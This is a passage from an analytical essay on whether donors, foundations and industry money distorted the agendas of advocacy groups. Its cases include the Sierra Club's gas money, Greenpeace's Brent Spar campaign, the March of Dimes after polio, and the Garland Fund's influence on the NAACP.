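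The members who voted in 1998 and 2004 did not know about Gelbaum. Even the club's president in 2004, Larry Fahn, said he did not know who the anonymous donors were. Gelbaum could therefore have influenced the votes only through Pope and the few others who knew. The leadership did fight hard for neutrality. High Country News reported that the entire board backed it in 1998, and the president at the time, Adam Werbach, had threatened to resign if the other side won.

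But the leaders had other reasons to resist. Robbie Cox, the club's president in 1996, told the Southern Poverty Law Center that the club had no evidence that immigration harmed the environment. Environmental-justice groups, which fight pollution in poor and minority neighbourhoods, also supported neutrality in 1998. By 2004, anti-immigration organisations were urging their supporters to join the club and vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Election Becomes a Fight Over Sierra Club’s Future*, and almost any leadership would have objected to that.

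In March 2004 Pope denied that the major anonymous donors had told the club whether they were happy or unhappy about the immigration dispute. His denial is hard to reconcile with what Gelbaum told Weiss seven months later. That makes Pope a less reliable witness, but it does not show that he would have acted differently without Gelbaum's money.

Later events count somewhat against the theory that money was the main reason the club stayed neutral. Gelbaum announced in 2009 that he would greatly reduce his giving, and the ACLU, another of his beneficiaries, named the Sierra Club Foundation among the charities affected. In 2013 the club abandoned neutrality and supported a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, the opposite of the shift Gelbaum had feared.

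Gelbaum's money most clearly affected the club's spending. According to Weiss, the gifts paid for a tenfold expansion of its programmes taking young people into the wilderness. Gelbaum was paying for similar trips elsewhere and cared about them deeply. Nobody accused the club of betraying its purpose by running these trips, but Gelbaum's enthusiasm for them probably changed its staff's daily work more than the immigration dispute did.

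### The Sierra Club's gas money

Between 2007 and 2010, the Sierra Club also secretly accepted more than $25 million from the gas industry for Beyond Coal, its campaign against coal-fired power stations. Walsh (2012), in *How Sierra Club Took Millions From Gas Industry*, revealed that most of it came from Aubrey McClendon, chief executive of the gas company Chesapeake Energy. Gas competes with coal to generate electricity, so McClendon stood to benefit from every coal plant the campaign stopped.

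Pope was publicly enthusiastic about gas during these years. He told the trade magazine *Oil and Gas Investor* in early 2008 that gas was "at the top" among fossil fuels. Some local members were already worried about fracking, the technique of breaking up underground rock to release gas. In Sierra Club's *Fracking* (2012), the club's New York chapter recalled that its members met with resistance and kept hearing that the country needed gas as a "bridge fuel". They suspected something was wrong, and many felt relieved when the donations became public.

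Michael Brune, who replaced Pope in 2010, writes in Sierra Club's *Clean Energy* that he learned about the money soon afterwards, while scientists and local chapters were warning the club about the risks of gas drilling. The board ended the arrangement and turned down roughly $30 million more. "We cannot accept money from an industry we need to change", Brune wrote. But Politico's *Sierra Club took $26M from natural gas* (2012) quotes Chesapeake's spokesman as claiming that the decision was mutual.

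The Sierra Club waited about two more years to tell its members about the donations. It gave the story to *Time* in February 2012, the same week that Corporate Crime Reporter was pressing it about money from the gas industry. It then launched a campaign called Beyond Natural Gas, and by September it was trying to block gas exports from three states (Sierra Club, 2012).

The donations, the secrecy and the change of policy are all on record. The money may have had little to do with the club's view of gas, although the sequence looks like mission capture followed by recovery under a new director. Brune said in 2012 that five years earlier most environmental groups had regarded gas as a clean but flawed alternative to coal, and most of them did not depend on McClendon's money. McClendon may simply have looked for a group that already agreed with him and helped it to do more, which would make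 the donations a case of channelling rather than capture.

The chapters' complaint is the strongest evidence that the donor's money led the club to act against its aims. Opposing coal was consistent with those aims, whoever paid for it. Discouraging local members from fighting gas drilling is harder to justify, particularly when they lived near the wells and knew things the national office did not. The evidence that the money influenced this decision is still circumstantial, because a leader who sincerely believed in gas as a bridge fuel would have discouraged them too. A memo or an email about the donor's likely reaction would settle the question, but none has come to light.

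The anti-coal campaign did not depend on gas money for long. In 2011 Bloomberg Philanthropies, the foundation of the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, pledged $50 million to it. Taking a company's money also does not always keep a group quiet. The American Lung Association had accepted donations from Chesapeake too, yet in 2012 it urged the EPA to make gas drillers cut their methane emissions.

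### Greenpeace and the Brent Spar

Greenpeace takes no money from companies or governments, so neither can buy a change in its policy. It relies on large numbers of individual supporters, so it has to keep the public interested. Critics who think this distorts a group's judgement usually cite Greenpeace's 1995 campaign over the Brent Spar.

The Brent Spar was a huge buoy that Shell had used to store oil in the North Sea. In early 1995 the British government approved Shell's plan to sink it in the deep Atlantic. Greenpeace activists occupied it on 30 April and released film of Shell's attempts to remove them. Drivers in Germany and elsewhere boycotted Shell's petrol stations, and on 20 June the company gave up the plan.

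Near the end of the campaign, Greenpeace claimed that the buoy still contained about 5,500 tonnes of oil. In September the director of Greenpeace UK, Peter Melchett, wrote to Shell to apologise for the error, explaining that the activists had sampled a pipe leading to the storage tanks, not the tanks themselves. An independent Norwegian survey later found no more than about 100 tonnes. A group of scientists advising the British government concluded that sinking the buoy would have had only a small effect on the deep sea.

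If the harm from one buoy, the Brent Spar, is the right measure, Greenpeace spent a great deal of effort on a minor problem that looked spectacular on television. Greenpeace argued that the Brent Spar would set a precedent, since the oil industry would eventually have to dispose of hundreds of other installations in the region. The campaign's message was new and dramatic, but Greenpeace had for years opposed dumping waste at sea.

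Later events support the argument about precedent. In 1998 the governments of the north-east Atlantic agreed to ban the dumping of disused offshore installations, with some exceptions for the largest structures. Greenpeace had kept pressing for this after media coverage faded, so it used public attention to win something larger than the issue that had attracted it. The ban may still not have been worth the effort, since the same money and volunteers might have prevented more damage by working on overfishing.

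People still disagree about Greenpeace's motives. The false figure may have been an honest mistake, or people at Greenpeace may not have wanted to check a number that helped the campaign so much. Melchett's apology makes deliberate deception less likely but doesn't rule out carelessness. The mistake cannot explain the campaign's success, because the occupation and the boycott were well under way before Greenpeace published the figure.

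### Which groups foundations funded

Foundations don't need to keep the public interested, so they could in principle fund the problems that ordinary donors neglect. In *Foundations and the Environmental Movement* (2005), Robert Brulle and J. Craig Jenkins examined which American environmental groups received foundation grants. Most of the money went to established, professional organisations that protected land and wildlife or sought reform through science and law. Environmental-justice groups and those demanding more radical economic change received very little.

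A foundation that paid to protect wetlands and other aquatic habitats was following expert opinion, since the EPA's task force ranked their destruction as a high ecological risk. The task force ranked toxic waste dumps, which were central to the environmental-justice movement, as a medium or low risk nationally, despite the serious harm they did to some neighbourhoods. These rankings complicate the argument, made by some critics of large funders, that foundations steered the movement away from the people suffering most. Whether the foundations neglected the greater harm depends on how much weight one gives to ecosystems, and to harm concentrated on a few people who are already poor.

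The pattern of grants also cannot show that any group changed its agenda to get a grant. Foundations may have chosen organisations already doing work they liked, and small local groups may have lacked the staff to apply. The grants could still have had a large effect on the movement, because the groups that received them could hire lawyers and scientists while the others relied on volunteers.

Climate change is a useful later case because experts and funders agreed that the problem was serious. A major climate bill failed in the Senate in 2010, and the issue lost much of its political prominence. *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years* (Matthew Nisbet, 2018) reviews about $557 million in grants that 19 large American foundations made between 2011 and 2015. This continued funding gave climate groups some protection against the decline in attention that Downs described.

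But the foundations strongly preferred some solutions to others. They concentrated on renewable energy, energy efficiency and campaigns against fossil fuels, and gave little or nothing to promote nuclear power or carbon capture at power stations, though some energy experts thought that cutting emissions would require both. The foundations' money kept groups working on a problem large enough to deserve their attention, but it also meant that groups could raise money for some solutions much more easily than for others.

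## Did health charities follow the burden of disease?

Health researchers come closer to having a common scale than the EPA's specialists, who had none for comparing a polluted river with a cancer risk. They can measure a disease's burden by its deaths, the years of life lost to those deaths, or its disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which add years lived with a disability, weighted by severity, to the years of life lost. They can then compare that burden with the donations, research grants and news stories the disease attracts.

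### The March of Dimes after polio

President Franklin Roosevelt, who had polio himself, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight the disease. The charity later took the name of its best-known appeal, the March of Dimes. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) uses the charity's archives to describe how it paid for research and patients' care with small gifts from tens of millions of people. The charity had about 3,100 county chapters.

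According to PBS, the foundation was receiving nearly half of all donations to health charities by 1954, although tuberculosis, heart disease and cancer were greater threats to public health. PBS puts polio at 100,000 cases a year, which seems far too high. *Basil O'Connor*, the Lasker Foundation's award citation for the charity's president, gives an average of 38,700 for 1950–54. The lower figure makes polio's share of donations look even more disproportionate.

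At this point the foundation had not drifted from the mission Roosevelt gave it. Parents feared polio, and the foundation was very good at asking for money. The donations may still have been well spent. They helped to produce Jonas Salk's vaccine, which proved safe and effective in 1955, and by 1957 cases had fallen to 5,500. Money could not have bought a vaccine against heart disease in those years, so spending on polio may have done more good per dollar than the disease's burden suggests.

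The organisation's president, Basil O'Connor, foresaw that success would threaten it. In 1951 he compared himself to a head of General Motors whose car was about to be "declared obsolete". He later hired Melvin Glasser, a child-welfare activist, to plan for the future. In 1954 Gallup asked 2,000 Americans what else they might support, and researchers from Columbia University interviewed another 1,000, along with 234 chapter leaders.

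The Columbia sociologist David Sills wrote *The Volunteers* (1957) about the foundation. According to e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, the case raised the question of what happens to volunteers' energy once they have done the job. When an organisation achieves its aim and takes up another, Sills called this "succession of goals", which is different from abandoning an aim it has not achieved.

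Glasser drew up 28 criteria for a new cause. One was that it had to threaten people of every region and class, so that the foundation could keep raising small gifts from many donors. He also gathered statistics on illness and found 16 areas that needed urgent attention. One possibility was the care of old people, which he considered a huge public health concern. O'Connor thought the public would see it as welfare, the chapters would take no interest and it offered no clear path for research. The leaders also rejected mental illness, partly because they expected its stigma to put donors off and partly because they had little relevant research to apply.

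*Defining preventable birth defects* (Dron, 2025) quotes internal memos in which staff discussed fundraising more frankly. Glasser told O'Connor in 1954 that people often gave out of "fantasy hope", and that even a slight promise of an eventual cure would keep them giving. The staff also recorded a serious objection to choosing birth defects: the foundation would have to refuse care to most of the affected children, because medicine could not yet treat those with intellectual disabilities or several malformations at once.

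In July 1958 O'Connor announced that the foundation would work on birth defects and arthritis as well as polio, and described it as a "flexible" force that could take on new health problems as they arose. He had prepared an answer in case journalists asked whether this was "a blank check to do whatever you choose". Donations had peaked at more than $64 million in 1954, and the new programme did not stop their decline. By 1959 chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for treating polio patients. O'Connor had promised to keep paying for that treatment, but stopped in 1960. The foundation gave up arthritis in 1964 to concentrate on birth defects, and in 1965 its donations rose for the first time in a decade.

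There is a good case for calling this goal displacement. The leaders wanted to keep the organisation and looked for a problem that would suit it. O'Connor said closing it would be "a criminal disservice to the American people". Dron adds that the publicity grouped hundreds of different conditions together and presented them as preventable, though many were not. The new cause was also unlikely to leave the foundation without work again, because nobody could eliminate birth defects the way a vaccine could eliminate polio.

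On the other hand, the foundation had largely achieved its original aim, so the new work displaced little. It also met a real need, because birth defects accounted for a larger share of childhood illness and death as fewer children died of infections. The foundation paid for treatment centres, and in 1976 it called for a network of intensive care units for premature babies. It also handed arthritis over to a reorganised arthritis charity, which an organisation that cared only about its own size would have been less likely to do. But this was a small sacrifice, because donors were not responding to the arthritis appeal.

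On balance, "successful adaptation" is a fair description of the move away from polio, but the charity's own needs strongly influenced its choice of next cause. The clearest losers were polio patients, whose medical bills it had promised to pay. The charity's officials now stress continuity. In Associations Now's *Birth Defects Prevention Month Continues March of Dimes’ Evolution* (2020), its chief medical officer points out that polio caused long-term disability as well as death. That is true, but such a loose link would have justified taking up almost any serious illness.

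The foundation had asked thousands of people what they would support, yet it still chose a programme that failed to attract them. A group can have a strong incentive to follow the public and still misjudge what people will support.

### Lobbying for research money

Governments can spend far more on a disease than a charity can raise, so many patient groups lobby for public research money. The sociologist Rachel Kahn Best studied US federal research funding for 53 diseases between 1989 and 2007, covering money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, and the Department of Defense. According to Mic's *Want National Institutes Of Health Research Funding?*, Best found that each $1,000 spent on lobbying for a disease was associated with $25,000 more in research funding for it the following year.

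Lobbying may not have caused all of that increase, because groups have more reason to lobby when a scientific advance or a sympathetic committee makes success likely. *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, a later study of rare diseases, also found that lobbying was associated with more support in Congress, but the same doubt applies to that result.

Best also found that lobbying changed how officials decided what to fund. As The Society Pages summarises it, advocates persuaded policymakers to think of patients, rather than researchers, as the people who benefit from research money. HIV then received much more than any other disease, so almost every other group could complain that its own disease got too few "dollars per death". Deaths became a main criterion for dividing the money, and in this respect lobbying pushed officials towards following the burden of disease.

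The same change encouraged officials to ask which patients deserved help. Lung and liver cancer kill many people, but their funding grew more slowly than the number of deaths and the amount of lobbying would predict. Many people associate these cancers with smoking and drinking and blame the patients. Best also worried about "diseases that kill so quickly that people don't have time to lobby".

Deaths remain a poor predictor of research funding. *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) compares NIH funding for 27 diseases with five measures of burden, using data from 1994 to 2019. The main results exclude HIV because its funding was so high relative to its burden that it distorted the rest. For each measure, the paper calculates R², the share of the variation in funding that burden accounts for in a simple linear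 model. In 2019, R² ranged from 0.8% to 5.1%, depending on the measure. Over the whole period, DALYs had the highest average R², at about 13%.

Other studies have found a closer link between burden and funding. *Assessment of Prevention Research Measuring Leading Risk Factors and Causes of Mortality* cites two in which diseases with a greater burden tended to get more NIH money. Both sets of results can be right, because burden can be related to funding without explaining most of the differences in it. With only 26 or 27 diseases, the results also depend a good deal on the choice of diseases and statistical method.

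Lobbying is only one possible reason for the mismatch. Another is that budgets change slowly, so a disease that was once well funded tends to stay well funded. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* found that AIDS, breast cancer and diabetes had been getting more funding than their burden predicted, and still were about ten years later. This could make an early campaign very valuable, since the group may keep the gain long after public interest has faded.

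New money can also change how scientists describe their work. In 2016 Congress sharply increased funding for Alzheimer's disease. Carter and Gevorkian report that some researchers responded by adding references to Alzheimer's to grants that had little to do with it. In the terms used for campaign groups, these scientists changed their message but kept their work much the same.

Research money could also be shared out fairly by the chance of a discovery, which is better for some diseases than others. But in Zeringue's *Rachel Kahn Best's "Common Enemies"* (2019), Best warns that favouring these diseases could widen existing gaps, because funding draws researchers to a field and enables them to make discoveries. A disease that has had no research funding can therefore look unpromising.

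### Do popular diseases take money from others?

American disease campaigns tend to avoid stigmatised illnesses and controversial demands. Best (2019) finds in *Common Enemies* that many focus on raising awareness and funding research, and much less on prevention or access to treatment. Reformers have repeatedly tried to launch broader public health campaigns, but donors never responded to these as enthusiastically. As McCarthy and Zald expected in a crowded field, it can be easier to raise money for a narrow goal than for a broad one.

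Best nevertheless argues that popular campaigns did not take money from other causes. Buying stamps to fight tuberculosis and giving dimes for polio taught millions of Americans to donate and volunteer. Best thinks that without these campaigns there would have been less charity, and that without lobbying for breast cancer research the NIH would have had a smaller budget and no more to spend on hepatitis. Campaigns can also help more radical groups. Breast Cancer Action, an environmental health group, used Breast Cancer Awareness Month to criticise companies that put pink ribbons on their advertising while selling products containing carcinogens.

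Best has decades of data on the whole field to support this argument, but nobody can observe what Americans would have done with their money without the polio campaign. The argument is also stronger for money than for attention, which is consistent with Hilgartner and Bosk's account of how problems compete.

News coverage is a poor guide to the burden of disease. Armstrong, Carpenter and Hojnacki (2006), in *Whose deaths matter?*, followed print and broadcast coverage of seven diseases over 19 years and concluded that coverage depended on who suffered from a disease as well as how many did. FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025) describes a more recent comparison of US deaths with coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Homicide and drug overdoses got a larger share of coverage than of deaths, while heart disease and cancer got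 a smaller one. This is partly because a death from heart disease is rarely a surprise, but it makes it harder for a charity for a common disease to get noticed.

### AIDS activism and its effects on other diseases

AIDS is the main exception to the neglect of stigmatised diseases. In the 1980s many Americans blamed patients, most of whom were gay men or people who injected drugs, for their illness. Yet AIDS later received more research money relative to its burden than any other disease in Carter and Gevorkian's study.

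Steven Epstein's *Impure Science* (1996) explains how patients and their allies became involved in AIDS research. ACT UP, a protest group that began in New York in 1987, demonstrated at government agencies, and some of its members taught themselves virology and the statistics of drug trials. They objected to making dying people wait years for a drug, and to trials that excluded anyone taking other medicines, since most patients were taking several. Scientists came to accept some of these arguments on their merits, and in the early 1990s activists had seats on the committees that planned the government's AIDS trials.

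These changes helped other patients too. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, created an accelerated route for approving drugs on early signs of benefit, with further trials to follow. The route was open to drugs for any serious illness, and makers of cancer drugs have since used it heavily. But patients may take a drug for years before anyone knows whether it works. Some AIDS activists came to worry about this, and by 1994 they were asking the FDA to require larger trials.

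HIV research also produced discoveries that were useful for other diseases. Carter and Gevorkian point out that drugs that block HIV's enzymes helped scientists develop similar treatments for hepatitis C. This may partly explain why the NIH spends so much on HIV, although they regard that as an open question. They also measured disease burden only within the United States, which leaves out most people in the world who have HIV and might benefit from the research.

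The dispute over aid to poorer countries is harder to settle. In the 2006 editorial *HIV/AIDS and the rest of the global health agenda*, Shiffman welcomed the attention to HIV but asked how it was affecting other health problems. Annual funding for HIV in low- and middle-income countries had grown 28-fold between 1996 and 2005, to $8.3 billion. In a 2008 study of donors' commitments, Shiffman found that AIDS's share of health aid had risen from about 5% in 1992–93 to about 30% in 2003–05.

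A response from the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, emphasised that total health aid had also grown in Shiffman's figures, from $2.7 billion to $11.1 billion after inflation. On these numbers, AIDS took a much larger share, but aid for everything else still roughly tripled, from about $2.6 billion to $7.8 billion. Of the other three categories Shiffman used, only family planning shrank. Aid for other causes might have grown faster without the spending on AIDS, or more slowly if AIDS had not made donors care about global health.

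The effect on clinics matters more than donors' totals, because a nurse who moves to an HIV programme stops doing other work. Medical Xpress (2012) summarises the opposing argument that HIV money also paid for laboratories, disease surveillance and staff that other patients could use. Grépin (2012), in *HIV donor funding has both boosted and curbed ...*, looked at sub-Saharan Africa between 2003 and 2010 and found evidence of both effects, which is probably the best short answer to the question.

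### Drug companies and patient groups

Companies that sell treatments have an interest in what patient groups ask for. *Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (McCoy, Carniol and colleagues, 2017) examined the 104 largest American groups, each with an income of more than $7.5 million. At least 83% took money from drug, medical-device or biotechnology companies, according to KFF Health News' *Patient Advocacy Groups Rake In Donations From Pharma*. The true proportion may be higher, because 13 of the 18 groups that reported no industry money did not disclose their donors. Only one group said that it refused industry money. *Industry Ties Common among Nonprofit Patient Advocacy Groups* (Emery, 2017) adds that an industry official led the board in 12% of the groups.

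Smaller groups take industry money less often. MDedge's *Two-thirds of patient advocacy groups receive industry funding* (2017) reports a survey answered by 289 leaders of groups with a median income of nearly $300,000. About 67% of the groups had some industry funding, and 12% of those got more than half their income from it. Only 8% of the leaders said they had felt pressure to conform to corporate donors' interests.

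The 8% figure is only partly reassuring, because some leaders may not want to admit to pressure, even in a survey. Questions about pressure would also miss channelling, both in patient groups and in groups that take money from AI companies. McCoy told Penn Medicine that the law should make companies report their payments to patient groups, as they already had to for doctors and teaching hospitals. Until companies report these payments, researchers have to rely largely on what the groups choose to publish.

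The American Pain Foundation depended on industry far more than most health charities. It called itself the largest US organisation for people in pain, and in 2010 it received 90% of its $5 million income from drug and device companies. ProPublica's *Senate Panel Investigates Drug Company Ties to Pain Groups* reports that the foundation's guides for patients, journalists and policymakers played down the risks of opioid painkillers and exaggerated their benefits. In May 2012 Senators Max Baucus and Charles Grassley wrote to the foundation, several other pain organisations and three opioid makers. *Senate Launches Probe into Pain Organizations, Pharmaceutical Industry*, in Becker's ASC Review, reports that the senators asked the companies for records of payments going back to 1997.

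The foundation closed the same day, though apparently not because of the inquiry. Its board had voted to dissolve it five days earlier because it could not cover its costs, according to RAPS (2012), a professional society for people who work on drug regulation. ProPublica had published its first investigation of the foundation's funding the previous December, which may have made companies reluctant to give, though nobody has shown that it did. A group that gets 90% of its money from one industry is unlikely to survive if that industry stops giving.

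The Senate inquiry achieved little at first. Three years later, BuzzFeed News' *The Senate's Painkiller Investigation Is Dead In The Water* described doctors asking what had become of the evidence. A later Senate report found that opioid makers had paid millions to nonprofits. In Pain News Network's *Senate Report Finds Opioid Makers Paid Millions to Non-Profits*, Lynn Webster, a pain doctor whom the Senate had investigated, objects that companies fund groups in almost every area of medicine, and that illicit fentanyl was by then causing most of the harm. The point about fentanyl is fair, but it does not excuse guides that misled patients about opioids.

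The foundation had chosen an important problem. Foreman (2012), in *Pain Foundation's Drug Money Was A Shame, But So Is Group's Demise*, regretted both its funding and its closure, and was writing a book about pain as America's "biggest health problem". The foundation could have scored well on a comparison of money with disease burden, because a great many people live with serious pain, but the trouble was what it told them about one of the treatments.

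### What predicted distortion

In these cases, money and attention followed sympathy for the victims more closely than the number of people who were ill. The March of Dimes could raise money more easily for children in leg braces than for psychiatric patients, and lung cancer patients did badly even when they had lobbyists. Donors at the Paris zoo similarly preferred a lynx to a critically endangered lemur.

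Stigma did less damage when the people affected could organise themselves. People with AIDS were what McCarthy and Zald call beneficiary constituents, meaning that they supported the movement and stood to benefit from it directly. They also knew more about their illness than a distant donor could. Patients cannot organise in this way if their disease kills within weeks, or if they are too ill or too ashamed to campaign.

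When a group depended heavily on a company with something to sell, the distortion was narrower, affecting what the group said about solutions more than which problems it took up. This was true of the American Pain Foundation and probably of the Sierra Club in its dealings with the gas industry. The share of income that comes from the company seems to matter, since a group that gets 5% of its money from a company can afford to lose it. But these are two notorious cases, and most groups with industry money have never had a comparable scandal.

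A change of mission was a poor predictor of whether a charity received a disproportionate share of donations. The March of Dimes' share of Americans' donations was most disproportionate while it was still fighting polio, before it changed its mission.

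## What do professional staff and large funders do to a movement?

The March of Dimes had so many small donors that no one donor could tell it what to work on. A foundation that pays for much of a movement's work, however, can change what groups do (capture) or choose which groups grow (channelling).

### Telling capture from channelling

Suppose a movement consists of two groups, each with $100,000 a year. One organises marches and the other brings lawsuits. A foundation that prefers lawsuits gives the litigators another $300,000. Lawsuits now account for 80% of the movement's spending, up from 50%, although nobody in either group has changed their mind. The foundation could instead offer the $300,000 to the marchers on condition that they spend it on lawsuits. The movement would spend just as much on lawsuits, but three-quarters of the marchers' budget would now go to work the foundation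 chose.

Grant records are often enough to detect channelling, in which money goes to groups that were already doing what the funder likes, while other groups apply without success or never apply. Capture is harder to detect because the evidence is in the group's own minutes, letters and draft proposals. A historian would look for what the group wanted before it met the funder, for issues that disappear between its first draft and the version the funder approves, and for staff who objected.

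A lack of such letters doesn't prove independence, because a group that correctly guesses what a foundation wants and applies for exactly that has no disagreement to put in writing.

### Foundation money and black protest

In *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), the sociologists J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert tested whether outside money had started the black civil-rights movement or tamed it. They extended Doug McAdam's series of protest events, compiled from newspapers, and compared it with data on foundation grants. The lecture slides *Organizational Issues* (2014), from the University of Wisconsin, summarise the result on timing as "Mobilization precedes external funding". Grants peaked after the protests did, so foundations were responding to a movement that already existed.

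Most of the money went to moderate organisations, and much of it to professional ones that lobbied or went to court. The Wisconsin reading guide *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization* says the money "did not fund the 'revolution'". Jenkins and Eckert concluded that the foundations had channelled the movement more than they had co-opted its leaders. The timing of the grants cannot show why the foundations made them. Some officials may have wanted to support a just cause, while others may have been frightened by riots and wanted calmer leaders to succeed.

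Herbert Haines's study of civil-rights funding from 1957 to 1970 found that as some groups became more militant, outside donors responded by giving more to the moderate ones. The lecture slides plot the incomes of seven organisations on a scale that runs to $16 million a year, but without the National Urban League, one of the most moderate, the other six fit on a scale that runs to $3.5 million. The radical groups therefore increased the movement's total income but received little of the increase.

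Channelling may not be the only way funders shape a movement. Robert Allen argued in 1969 that the Ford Foundation had used grants to move the Congress of Racial Equality, one of the more militant groups, from black power towards black capitalism. According to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Erica Kohl-Arenas similarly found that foundations repeatedly encouraged the Californian farmworker movement to provide services instead of pursuing radical politics. Total grant figures can't confirm or refute these claims, because both are about what happened inside particular groups.

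### The NAACP and the Garland Fund

The best-documented claim of movement capture is about the NAACP in 1929 and 1930. In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis defines movement capture as private funders using their money to influence the decisions of civil-rights organisations. Francis argues that a white-led foundation used its money to move the NAACP from fighting racial violence to fighting segregated schools.

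In 1916 the NAACP began a large campaign against lynching, the killing of people, most of them black men, by white mobs. It investigated murders, placed newspaper advertisements and lobbied for a federal law, which passed the House but failed in the Senate. In 1923 it won *Moore v. Dempsey*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that a trial dominated by a mob was not fair. Yet the NAACP became famous for its lawsuits over schools, which led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against school segregation.

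The foundation was the American Fund for Public Service, better known as the Garland Fund. Charles Garland, who did not want the million dollars he had inherited, gave it to the Fund in 1922. Roger Baldwin of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) chose the directors, most of them white radicals. James Weldon Johnson, who ran the NAACP for most of the 1920s, was the only black director.

Francis read the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings from 1911 to 1940 and counted how often racial violence, labour, education and voting came up. Racial violence came up most often in every year up to 1931. After that, mentions of education rose sharply. The NAACP was short of money. Before the Garland Fund, no foundation had supported it and nobody had given it $1,000 or more.

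Garland had told the directors not to use conditions to control the groups they funded. But in May 1929, as the money ran down, the board stopped accepting applications and began considering only projects that its own members or committees sponsored. A committee of Johnson and two white directors, Morris Ernst and Lewis Gannett, took charge of civil rights. The plan for the NAACP then went through several versions.

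| Date | Author | Issues | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924 | Johnson | Lynching first, then legal defence, workers and farmers, with school funding last | None given |
| October 1929 | The Fund's committee | Schools, voting, railways and juries, plus $10,000 for lynching | $294,000–314,000 |
| May 1930 | The Fund's committee | Schools, railway cars, juries and housing | $100,000 |
| 1933 | The Fund's committee | Schools and interstate transport | $20,000 requested, $10,000 approved |
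| 1934 | Charles Houston, the NAACP's lawyer | Schools | $10,000 |

Francis cites letters from early 1930. In January, Johnson asked Walter White, a senior NAACP official, what the organisation was doing for black workers. White sent a list that began with *Moore v. Dempsey* and did not mention education. In March, Ernst complained that White was taking too long over cost estimates for the new plan. Johnson advised White to find out what Ernst wanted, and guessed that it was "the legalistic ones". White then told Ernst, "I will give you what you want", and later sent a draft, saying he had "no pride of authorship" in it.

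These letters show that White was willing to write whatever Ernst would support, and that he resented having to guess. They are weaker evidence that Ernst wanted schools in particular, because the passages Francis quotes are about costs, lawsuits and possible plaintiffs, and the cases White names in them are about voting. The table supports Francis on lynching, which fell from first place in Johnson's memo to the smallest item in the committee's budget and then disappeared. But the final choice of schools alone came later. By then the Depression had destroyed most of the Fund's money, and Houston, who was black and worked for the NAACP, decided that $10,000 could not pay for two campaigns.

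### Who changed whom?

The legal historian John Fabian Witt has disputed this account for years. In a 2020 exchange with Francis, he argued that the NAACP's leaders had quietly redirected the Fund's money to an agenda they already had (summarised in Dan Ernst, *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund*, 2020).

The evidence for this comes from draft chapters of a history of the Fund that Witt (2020) circulated to a seminar. The NAACP's founding platform of 1909 demanded "a free and complete education" for black people, and its 1911 agenda began with a study of black schools. In February 1923, before the NAACP had any large grant for the purpose, its board set up a committee on southern schools at the request of W. E. B. Du Bois, the editor of its magazine.

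The Fund, by contrast, refused grants for children's education as a matter of policy. Du Bois asked it for $5,000 to study how southern states underfunded black schools, and Baldwin told him in January 1925 that black education was "a little out of our field". Baldwin tried to get other foundations to pay instead. Du Bois and Johnson won the directors over by arguing that black workers could not join unions in large numbers until they had a decent education, and the Fund approved the grant in May 1925.

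This evidence weakens one of Francis's main arguments, that education was one of the Fund's two favourite causes. The Fund used the word broadly in its papers. The 1924 programme Francis quotes is about "propaganda for economic and social emancipation", and the Fund recorded its first grant against lynching as money for an "educational campaign". Its support for education in this sense did not necessarily mean it wanted to sue over schools.

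The NAACP also had its own reasons to look beyond lynching. By its count, lynchings fell from 61 in 1922 to 28 in 1923, and there had been only three in 1924 when Johnson reported the figures that May. Johnson gave the publicity campaign much of the credit. According to Witt, by 1926 the NAACP had chosen to save some of the Fund's money for the campaign rather than spend it all. It would probably have spent the money if it had still considered lynching its most urgent problem.

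Francis answers some of this. Du Bois supported many causes and was losing influence at the NAACP by 1930, when the final grant left out his magazine, to his annoyance. Johnson had a voice on the board, but he was one black director among white ones who controlled the money. In 1933 Walter White was still protesting that the NAACP had lost issues it cared about. Francis also thinks that calling the change "strategic" hides how little choice a poor black organisation had when a rich white one made an offer.

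Witt's finished book, *The Radical Fund* (2025), puts less emphasis on who captured whom. *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)* (Witt, 2025) describes the outcome as "neither capture nor cooptation, but instead mutual remaking". Black organisations learned from union organisers, and the white radicals learned how much racism in the unions stood in the way of a labour movement. *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)* (Witt, 2025) adds that the legal campaign was itself meant to help black workers organise, by educating them and protecting them from violence.

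The book also shows that the Fund was divided. Communist directors and their allies, including Baldwin, opposed the NAACP grant, which passed by a single vote. Speaking of what "the Fund" wanted is therefore misleading, though Ernst could still have used his position to shape the plan. Witt also found that grants increasingly went to projects that insiders sponsored, such as the NAACP campaign. This could mean that Ernst was directing the NAACP through the Fund, or that Johnson was using the Fund to help the NAACP.

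Reviewers have not settled this question. *The Radical Fund Behind Brown* (2025) calls it "facile" to see the school desegregation cases as a middle-class project of elite lawyers and philanthropists.

ZNetwork's *A review of The Radical Fund* criticises Witt for dwelling on what philanthropy can nurture and saying too little about how money can distort recipients' work.

The Fund probably changed the NAACP's agenda, but by less than Francis claims. It decided that its money would go to lawsuits and that none would go to work against lynching. But it did not introduce the NAACP to the problem of schools, and the Fund itself had once needed persuading to take an interest in them. The NAACP also kept bringing school cases for two decades, although the Fund's promised $100,000 had shrunk to a fraction of that by 1933. Money alone can't explain this, though a group that has hired lawyers and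 won its first cases may find it hard to stop.

A grant for one of a movement's activities need not reduce its other work. Witt, writing about tax law, argues that if lawsuits become cheaper, a movement will give up other tactics only if it sees lawsuits as a substitute for them. If it thinks the tactics work best together, it can use the savings to do more of both. The NAACP could likewise have spent its members' money on fighting lynching while the Fund paid for lawyers. It did return to Congress with anti-lynching bills in the 1930s, but Francis reports that the school cases took up most of its resources.

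### What paid staff change

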